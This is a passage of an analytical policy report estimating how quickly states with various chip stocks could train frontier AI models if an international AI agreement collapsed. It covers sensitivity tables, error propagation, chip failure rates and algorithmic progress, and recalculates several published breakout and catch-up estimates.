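| Usable stock | Double to half | 158–406 | 160–191 | 281 |
| Utilization | 45% to 20% | 204–364 | 166–186 | 262–335 |
| Pooling efficiency | B: 90% to 50%; C: 100% to 80% | One site | 168–183 | 281–300 |
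| Power | A and B: for 100% to 80% of chips; C: no limit to 100,000 chips | 240–282 | 171–176 | 281–345 |
| Assembly or installation rate | A: 7 to 60 days; B: 60 to 240 days; C: 1,190 to 200 chips a day | 240–255 | 111–291 | 254–463 |
| Preparation time | A and B: 14 to 90 days; C: 60 to 270 days | 225–285 | 171 | 240–366 |

The estimate for State A depends most on target compute, the one for State B on the time needed to link the sites, and the one for State C on the installation rate. If better satellite images of data centers gave a better chip count, the estimate for State A would improve, but the one for State B would hardly change. State C would use only 206,000 of its chips before the run ended, so halving or doubling its stock makes no difference.

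The power range for State A comes from *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), which estimates that a 100,000-GPU cluster needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. If the site supplies 145 megawatts and the chips need 180, about a fifth of them have to stay off. State C could have a much larger shortage because its chips have no electricity supply yet.

Some of the usable chips also have to be set aside as spares. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that spares would take up less than 1 percent of a very large cluster. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects 5 to 20 percent, based on two and a half years of failures on the Delta supercomputer. Part of the difference may come from how many working chips each broken one puts out of use. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates a cluster in which groups of 64 chips share each layer,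 and finds that 6 percent of the cluster becomes unavailable when 0.1 percent of the chips are broken. Setting aside 20 percent as spares would add 41 days for State A and five for State B.

### When more chips help

Doubling the chips halves the run time but leaves the rest of the breakout time unchanged. State A's run takes 69 percent of its breakout time, so doubling its chips shortens its breakout time by 34 percent. State B's run takes 12 percent, so doubling its chips shortens its breakout time by 6 percent.

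A state passes from one regime to the other when the run takes as long as everything else combined. At that point, doubling the chips shortens the breakout by a quarter. The stock at which this happens is:

crossover stock = chip-days required ÷ (days before the run + days after it) ÷ pooling efficiency

For State A and the lower target, that is 16.5 million ÷ (45 + 30), or about 220,000 chips.

| State | Target (FLOP) | Days outside the run | Crossover stock |
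|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5e26 | 75 | 220,000 |
| A | 5e27 | 210 | 787,000 |
| B | 5e26 | 150 | 138,000 |
| B | 5e27 | 210 | 984,000 |
| C | 5e26 | 180 | 92,000 |
| C | 5e27 | 330 | None |

State B is far above its crossover for the lower target but almost exactly at it for the higher one. An estimator could therefore ignore the size of State B's stock for the lower target, but halving the stock would raise the breakout time for the higher target from 417 to 623 days.

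A larger stock continues to shorten State C's timeline beyond 92,000 chips, but only up to 206,000, because the state can't install more than that before the run finishes. Doubling the installation rate would still save 44 days. For the higher target, State C's run takes at least 402 days however many chips it has in storage, so the run always takes longer than the other work.

### How the errors combine

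Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that the usable chip stock is within a factor of 2 of the central estimate, utilization within a factor of 1.5, and target compute within a factor of 3. If all three were off by the full factor, and the errors all lengthened or all shortened the run, the estimated run time would be off by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because they will often partly cancel.

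Errors that multiply become errors that add when expressed as logarithms. Independent errors that add combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)²)) = exp(√(0.48 + 0.16 + 1.21)) ≈ 3.9

If the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, the run would take more than 3.9 times as long as the central estimate in one case in 20, and more than nine times as long in about one case in 250.

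State A's run of 165 days becomes a range of 42 to 645 days. Adding the 75 days of other work gives a breakout time of 117 to 720 days. For State B, the same errors give only 155 to 231 days. Its true range is wider, because the time needed to link the sites is also uncertain.

Target compute is the input to improve first, because it accounts for almost two thirds of the sum of the squares. Knowing it exactly would lower the combined factor from 3.9 to 2.2, while knowing utilization exactly would lower it only to 3.7. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), estimates of training compute should be accurate within a factor of two, or five for recent models whose developers disclosed little. The combined factor would be 2.9 with the first margin for the target and 6.0 with the second.

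### Errors with a common cause

The calculation above gives too narrow a range if the same problem affects several inputs. A hurried project with an inexperienced team will probably have low utilization and need a long time to prepare. Suppose State A gives its chips to a new team. At the middle values for such a team, utilization falls to 15 percent and preparation takes 540 days. The lower utilization alone would add 221 days to the breakout, and the longer preparation alone 495. Combined as independent errors, they would add 542 days, but because the team's inexperience causes both, they add the full 716 days, and the breakout takes 956 days.

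Some errors partly cancel out. If a state has more chips than the estimator thinks, its larger cluster will probably have lower utilization, so the extra chips will shorten the run less than they would if utilization stayed the same.

Common causes also affect the chip count. Epoch AI divides 2025 into three periods in its estimate of smuggling into China, and a good year for smugglers would raise the number of chips in all three. If each period had only its own random draw, high and low draws would cancel out and the range would be too narrow, so Epoch AI adds a random factor that all three share. Averaging the export and dealer estimates also narrows the range. The highest value is 5.5 times the lowest, compared with nine or ten times in each estimate alone. The averaged range may be too narrow, since both estimates rely heavily on what journalists found and could share the same errors.

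### When to use a simulation

The square-root rule is enough when run time takes up most of the breakout and the errors are independent. It doesn't work for the start date, which depends on the longer of assembly and preparation. Suppose each is equally likely to take 90 or 150 days, independently of the other. The run can start on day 90 only if both finish early, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it starts on day 150, so the average start is day 135. Using the average length of each, 120 days, would put the start 15 days too early.

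A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem by drawing a value for each input from its range, calculating the breakout time, and repeating this thousands of times. ChinaTalk used 200,000 draws for its estimate of smuggled chips. The middle result is the median, and dropping the lowest and highest 5 percent of results leaves a 90 percent range.

The simulation can account for inputs that share a cause by first drawing how competent the project is, then using that to set both utilization and preparation time. It can also assume that the state picks the fastest plan in each draw, such as training on half its sites while engineers link the rest. A simulation is worth the effort when assembly and preparation might take about equally long, when several inputs share a cause, or when the state has a choice of plans.

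More draws don't make the input ranges any better. No amount of simulation can show, for example, what share of chip smuggling investigators detect.

### How the answer ages

An estimate also goes out of date. The next table assumes that an agreement stops new chips, that 5 percent of the chips in use fail each year, that preparation takes as long as it does today, and that the state wants to match the best model from the day the agreement began. The column headings give the yearly reduction in the compute needed.

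| State | Today (days) | 1 year, no progress | 1 year, 3-fold | 1 year, 10-fold | 3 years, no progress | 3 years, 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 249 | 133 | 92 | 268 | 82 |
| B | 171 | 172 | 157 | 152 | 174 | 151 |
| C | 281 | 281 | 220 | 193 | 281 | 185 |

Progress in training methods affects the estimate much more than chip failures do. A state would have to lose two thirds of its chips each year to cancel out threefold annual progress.

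Losses that high are unlikely, though people disagree about how long chips last. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces that claim to a screenshot of what was apparently a paid interview. It offers better evidence from Titan, an American supercomputer where more than 95 percent of the best-cooled GPUs survived for three years.

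But Titan's failures were not independent. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, GPUs began failing in 2016 because one component on their circuit boards was corroding. A state whose chips are mostly one type could lose many of them at about the same time, and under an agreement it couldn't buy replacements.

The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain than the rate of chip failures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold. After one year, that range would put State A's breakout time between 78 and 162 days. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about ninefold for the most efficient models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts about 20-fold catch-up progress over the next year,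 with an 80 percent range of 2- to 200-fold.

Algorithmic progress could be slower under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements save more compute in larger runs. At 1e16 FLOP, progress over a decade could be only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. Part of the measured progress may therefore have come from making runs larger, which a cap would prevent. From the same experiments, Epoch AI calculates progress of 2.23-fold a year for runs of 1e23 FLOP, though the experiments went no higher than 1e18 FLOP. So threefold a year seems a reasonable middle value for a long agreement, while tenfold is plausible for the first year.

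Progress also lets more states break out. After three years of progress at the threefold rate, a state with 20,000 H100-equivalents could reach the level of the original lower target with a month of training. A register that covered only the largest clusters would miss many of the states able to do this.

Developers' skills would decline during the same period. If State A's developer needed 150 days to prepare after three years, the breakout would take 187 days instead of 82. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on the state's staff rather than its chips.

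### Common mistakes

The table lists five mistakes and how each would change an estimate for the lower target. The example for the third mistake is a state that has a frontier developer and 100,000 chips but needs a new building.

| Mistake | Correct result (days) | Mistaken result (days) | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking peak speed as delivered speed | 240 (State A) | 133 | Chips × peak speed × run time equals the target exactly |
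| Treating all national chips as one cluster | 171 (State B) | 92 | The chip count matches the national total, and linking the sites takes no time |
| Taking the fastest build as typical | 685 | 317 | Assembly takes about four months, whatever is already on the site |
| Leaving out experiments | 281–312 (State A) | 240 | The only compute in the estimate is for the final run |
| Reporting a range as a point | 117–720 (State A) | 240 | A single number of days, with no range |

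State A's original estimate may contain the fourth mistake. Its cluster has only 15 days between the end of retasking and the start of the run. At 20 percent utilization, that is enough for experiments worth 5 percent of the target, compared with the suggested allowance of 30 percent. The remaining experiments would add 41 to 72 days, depending on utilization, unless the developer had already done them before the breakout.

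The first four mistakes all make the breakout look faster than it would be, so they don't cancel out. A government that relied on an estimate that contained them might respond too hastily or reject an agreement that would have given it enough warning.

Reporting a single number instead of a range can mislead in either direction, and a government planning its response most needs to know the lower end. A point estimate can also change quickly. ChinaTalk's median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single smuggling case.

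## Testing published estimates

Most published figures relevant to breakout are estimates of something slightly different, such as how large a training run could get by a certain year or how long one small cluster would need. Before comparing them, an estimator has to recover the inputs, check the arithmetic and convert each result to the time from decision to finished model. The recalculations here assume 16-bit arithmetic and 35 percent utilization unless stated otherwise.

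### An American national project

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine that the US government takes over the country's private AI computing and spends as large a share of GDP on it as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program took at its peak. They conclude that this project could complete a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote.

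They calculate this in two ways. The first starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going to costs other than hardware and chips delivering 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. A 100-day run then gives 1.2e29 FLOP. The second projects Nvidia's American sales to about 27 million H100-equivalents, which Berg and Ho say would do 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed, and the 40 percent utilization they use elsewhere, the result is lower:

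27 million × 2e15 × 0.40 × 100 × 86,400 = 1.9e29 FLOP

The chips would need 64 percent utilization to reach 3e29 FLOP. The headline estimate of 2e29 FLOP is close to the corrected figure, so the error matters little. The choice of number format matters more, because with 16-bit arithmetic and 35 percent utilization, the same chips would do 8.2e28 FLOP, less than half the headline estimate.

The power figure has a larger problem. Berg and Ho estimate that the project needs 7.4 gigawatts, or 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. They start from an H100 server that needs 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, and assume that efficiency improves by 40 percent a year. At that rate, reaching 0.27 kilowatts would take almost five years, but their last chips ship in 2027. The figure works only if they also multiplied by the 40 percent utilization listed among their assumptions. That multiplication is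 a mistake, because chips that do 40 percent of their peak calculations still draw most of their full power. Without it, the project needs about 18.5 gigawatts.

Berg and Ho note that gas plants already planned for 2027 would add 8.8 gigawatts, which is enough if the project needs 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of what it needs at 18.5. They also consider expanding a planned site at Homer City, Pennsylvania, by taking 6 percent of the state's generating capacity. At 18.5 gigawatts, the project would have to take 29 percent. It could still spread its chips over several sites, since Duke University estimates that the grid has 100 gigawatts of spare capacity. But powering a single site, which Berg and Ho chose as the hardest case, looks much harder than they suggest. With only 7.4 gigawatts, the project could run about 11 million of its 27 million H100-equivalents.

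The main difficulty for a breakout is that most of these chips didn't exist yet. Berg and Ho value the relevant hardware in the United States in mid-2025 at $99 billion, which would buy about 2.2 million H100-equivalents at their prices, or 8 percent of the 27 million. This figure undercounts the chips because they wrote off a quarter of the hardware's value each year, although a three-year-old chip calculates as fast as it did when new.

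Their spending forecast has held up well. They assumed that Americans would spend about $230 billion a year on hardware, or $690 billion over three years. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive expected to sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. If 72 percent of those chips went to the United States, as in Epoch AI's customs analysis, they would be worth at least $720 billion.

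The chips seem to have arrived sooner than forecast, however. Extrapolating from the end of 2025 gives about 29 million H100-equivalents in the United States by September 2026, more than Berg and Ho expected for the end of 2027. Part of the difference is that they counted only Nvidia chips. The price of computing has also fallen faster than they assumed. At $4 million for a rack of 72 GB300s, a dollar buys about 50 percent more computing speed than they forecast for 2026.

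| Chips | H100-equivalents | Assumptions | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho's forecast for 2027 | 27 million | 8-bit, 40% utilization | 1.9e29 |
| Estimated US stock, September 2026 | 29 million | 8-bit, 40% utilization | 2.0e29 |
| Estimated US stock, September 2026 | 29 million | 16-bit, 35% utilization | 8.8e28 |
| Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle | 3.3 million | 16-bit, 35% utilization, 90% pooling efficiency | 9.0e27 |

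The last row is the most useful for a breakout estimate because it relies on three known sites rather than an extrapolated national total. Together, the three sites could perform eight times the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra in 100 days, and they would reach the higher target of 5e27 FLOP in 55 days.

The 100 days are an assumed length for the run and leave out everything before it. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a project can't jump three orders of magnitude in compute without a series of experiments and trial runs, and they suggest that this partly explains why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. The 180 days of preparation for the higher target come from the same model. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 40 times larger still, and nobody has prepared one on that scale.

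Berg and Ho also estimate what a government could gain without buying anything, which is their closest equivalent to a breakout. They think consolidating the country's computing would give the largest project four to five times as much as before, or about a year of normal growth. Multiplying Astra's 1.1e27 FLOP by four to five gives 4.4e27 to 5.5e27, about the same as the higher target.

### Sixteen H100s and 1,981 years

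The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A reader objected that this limit was too strict, because 16 H100s at 50 percent utilization would take 1,981 years to complete a training run of 5e26 FLOP. The arithmetic is correct. A co-author of the treaty replied that the chips could use 8-bit numbers, which halves the time to about 990 years.

The reader also calculated that 64 H100s would still need about 50 years even if training methods were ten times better. But if methods improved threefold each year, as assumed for a long agreement, they would be ten times better in just over two years. If that rate continued, the owner of 16 H100s would finish soonest by waiting seven years and then training for 11 months. Memory is a harder limit to get around, because 16 H100s hold 1.28 terabytes, enough to train a model with roughly 100 billion parameters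 by the usual method but not one with a trillion.

All these figures describe one small owner. A state with a million H100s has 62,500 times as many chips, and if it could train on all of them at the same utilization, the 1,981 years would become less than 12 days. The treaty would have states gather their chips into fewer declared data centers, where inspectors can watch them. That would make secret training harder, but it would also make an open breakout faster, because chips at a few large sites can be put to work on one model much more quickly.

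### Hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" on training, which could last ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train models to making "inference-only" chips. These could run approved models but would restrict the operations needed for training, and some would have a single model built into the circuits. As inference-only chips became more common, states would phase out the older chips.

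Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that a violation of a pause would be hard to hide. In the English version, published by Mint, they write that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips "for months or years at a time." They don't specify the type of chip or how far beyond Astra they mean. The table uses two targets, and the second is ten times Astra's estimated compute.

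| Chips at one site | H100-equivalents | Run time for 5e27 FLOP (days) | Run time for 1.1e28 FLOP (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100s | 200,000 | 827 | 1,819 |
| 200,000 GB200s | 500,000 | 331 | 728 |
| 500,000 GB200s | 1,250,000 | 132 | 291 |

"Months or years" is therefore a fair description of the run, but it isn't a lower limit on how long a state would need. Eichengreen and colleagues have in mind a violator who must pretend throughout that the chips are serving customers. A state in an open dash doesn't have to hide the run, so it can use as many chips as it can connect. The three American sites in the earlier table would finish the larger run in about four months. The comparison with Astra is also becoming outdated. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, the latest frontier model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, so a run that exceeds the original Astra may only match the current frontier.

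Fithian also argued in Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had just under 2 million, which doesn't clearly support the claim. It may have become true since then, because OpenAI has been adding chips quickly. Even if it has, OpenAI trained Astra on roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, a small part of what it has. The 530,000 that China could use under the earlier illustrative deductions would do the same amount of training in 86 days at 80 percent pooling efficiency.

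How long the proposed pause could last depends on how quickly states phase out old chips, which lengthens a breakout, and how quickly training methods improve, which shortens it. Suppose states removed 99 percent of the chips capable of training over ten years. Training a model at today's frontier would then take at least as long as it does now only if methods improved by less than about 1.6-fold a year. If they improved threefold a year, the compute needed would fall from 5e26 FLOP to below 1e22 FLOP within the decade, and a cluster of 16 H100s could do the training in less than three weeks. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the pause could last ten years or more only if training efficiency improves slowly enough.

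Inference-only chips would also be somewhat useful in a breakout. They couldn't calculate gradients, but they could run an approved model to generate training text, which would speed up preparation.

### Can a state redirect the chips an agreement allows?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, instead lets the number of chips keep growing. The United States and China agree in 2029 to restrain AI development and pause it in 2035. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and the agreement holds back research into better algorithms far more than hardware.

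The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this piles up "dry tinder." If the agreement collapsed, a state could quickly switch the extra chips from permitted work to the research and training that the agreement had prevented.

The scenario's figures suggest how much computing power a state could have when the deal starts. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power by then, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The middle of that range implies a world total of around 400 million. Today's 40 million would reach the same total by early 2029 if it grew 2.5-fold a year. A state with a tenth of that total would have 40 million H100-equivalents.

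If training compute for the best models kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier run in early 2029 would require about 6e28 FLOP, and the state would need 50 days to complete it. If an agreement then froze frontier training compute while the chip stock doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, the same run would take three days two years later.

Davidson is right that a state could redirect such chips quickly, at least those in large clusters with fast networks. Anthropic planned to take over Colossus 1 within a month. But the extra chips would shorten only the training run, not preparation or post-training. The table shows the breakout time for a state that has a million H100-equivalents when an agreement begins and breaks out three years later. It assumes that methods haven't improved and leaves out pooling losses. Preparation takes 150 days for the lower target and 300 for the higher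 one, because the developer is out of practice, and post-training takes 30 days.

| What the agreement does with the chips | H100-equivalents after 3 years | Breakout time for 5e26 FLOP (days) | Breakout time for 5e27 FLOP (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the stock double every six months | 64 million | 180 | 333 |
| Freezes the stock | 1 million | 197 | 495 |
| Removes 90 percent | 100,000 | 345 | 1,983 |

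Having 64 times as many chips shortens the breakout time by only 17 days for the lower target, but by more than five months for the higher one. Davidson's objection is therefore strongest when a state wants to go well beyond the existing frontier. Removing most of the existing chips would quadruple the breakout time for the higher target. An agreement that only stopped chip production would give much less protection, because it would leave a large stock in place.

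The AI Futures Project would let compute grow because new algorithms leak to secret projects and chips don't. If legal projects have far more chips than any hidden one, a cheater has trouble catching up. That argument concerns a secret violation, while Davidson is worried about an open collapse of the agreement, which a large permitted stock of chips can make worse, though it can also help against secret cheating. In its list of research questions, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that an agreement limiting mainly chips might be easier to enforce.

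Inference-only chips could ease this conflict, since the economy would get more computing power without a matching increase in training capacity. But replacing the existing chips would take years, and until then they could still be used for a dash.

The objection also depends on how much of its stock a state could hand to one developer. A 2026 model of attacks on data centers assumes that a government could transfer 90 percent of the surviving compute to its leading company in the month of the attack. That is too optimistic for a single training run, because the government would have to find the chips, connect them and shut down nearly all other AI services. A country under attack might tolerate the shutdown more readily than one that had started the crisis. The assumption may be reasonable for the model's purpose, which is to measure progress in AI research as a whole, because many experiments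 can run at scattered sites.

Applying the 90 percent assumption to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China gives 1.6 million instead of 530,000. At 80 percent pooling efficiency, the run for the lower target would take 13 days instead of 39. With 150 days of preparation and 30 of post-training, breakout time would fall from 219 days to 193. For the higher target, it would fall from 720 days to 456.

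### Estimates based on research and construction

Gan estimates catch-up time from research progress rather than chip counts. In his model, a follower closes the gap with a halted leader through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader:

monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × remaining gap

In Gan's model, the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models. In the base case, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and catches up in 12 months. An open breakout might end much of the diffusion, because the leader would cut off access to its models and researchers. Removing diffusion entirely, with the other parameters unchanged, lengthens the catch-up time to about 20 months.

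The base case also assumes a weak follower, whose own research is 7.6 times slower than the leader's would be at the same level. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so if compute were the only difference, the follower would have 1/58 of the leader's compute. China has about a seventh of the American stock. With that ratio and no diffusion, the formula gives ten months.

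| Follower, six months behind | Diffusion | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's base case | Yes | 12 |
| Gan's base case | No | 20 |
| One seventh of the leader's compute | No | 10 |
| The leader's compute | No | 4.4 |

The last figure also comes from Gan, whose formula reproduces it only when diffusion is left out. These times cover the research needed to match the frontier, but the model has no separate term for connecting chips or finding power. Its milestones and many of its parameters come from a scenario, so comparing the rows is more informative than relying on any single number.

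ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind in normal conditions, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. Following closely includes training on the output of American models, using efficiency gains that others have already proved, and buying the same practice environments for less. This lag differs from a breakout time because a state that commandeered most of its chips could move faster than its companies do, while one that lost access to American models might need longer to prepare. If China's preparation took 270 days instead of 150, the 219-day estimate would become 339.

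Finke based his proposed four-month notice period on construction time alone. Suppose the newcomer in his scenario has 100,000 H100s and matches xAI's record by housing them in four months. Its developer is about a year behind and needs 150 days to prepare, so it would reach the lower target on day 345.

A signatory with a frontier developer and the same number of chips could still win. If it gave notice on the day the other state began building, prepared during the four-month notice period and then started training, it would finish on day 315. It would lose if it took more than a month to notice the construction, or if the agreement forbade preparation during the notice period. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. It seems defensible here, but only because the other state also needs time to prepare and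 train, which Finke's calculation leaves out.

### The estimates on the same definitions

The next table applies the same definition of breakout time to the chip stocks behind these estimates. The American cases assume a frontier developer, while the others assume a developer about a year behind. For the lower target, the United States would use only Colossus 2, because linking it to the other two sites would take longer than the training.

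| Chip stock | H100-equivalents | Breakout time for 5e26 FLOP (days) | Breakout time for 5e27 FLOP (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large American sites | 3.3 million | 86 | 265 |
| 200,000 GB200s at one American site | 500,000 | 108 | 541 |
| 90 percent of the chips in China | 1.6 million | 193 | 456 |
| Illustrative usable stock in China | 530,000 | 219 | 720 |
| Finke's newcomer with a converted building | 100,000 | 345 | 1,983 |

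The cases agree fairly well for the lower target. All the breakout times fall between about three months and a year, although the largest stock is 33 times the smallest. Gan's estimate of 10 to 12 months for a follower is at the upper end of that range. These times are longer than the few days or weeks that run time alone would suggest for the larger stocks, but shorter than the years implied by calculations for a single small cluster.

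For the higher target, the answers range from nine months to more than five years, mostly because the chip stocks differ in size. *AI breakout time* sets a goal of at least two to three years, which only the newcomer would clearly meet, although that goal refers to dangerous capabilities rather than a fixed amount of compute.
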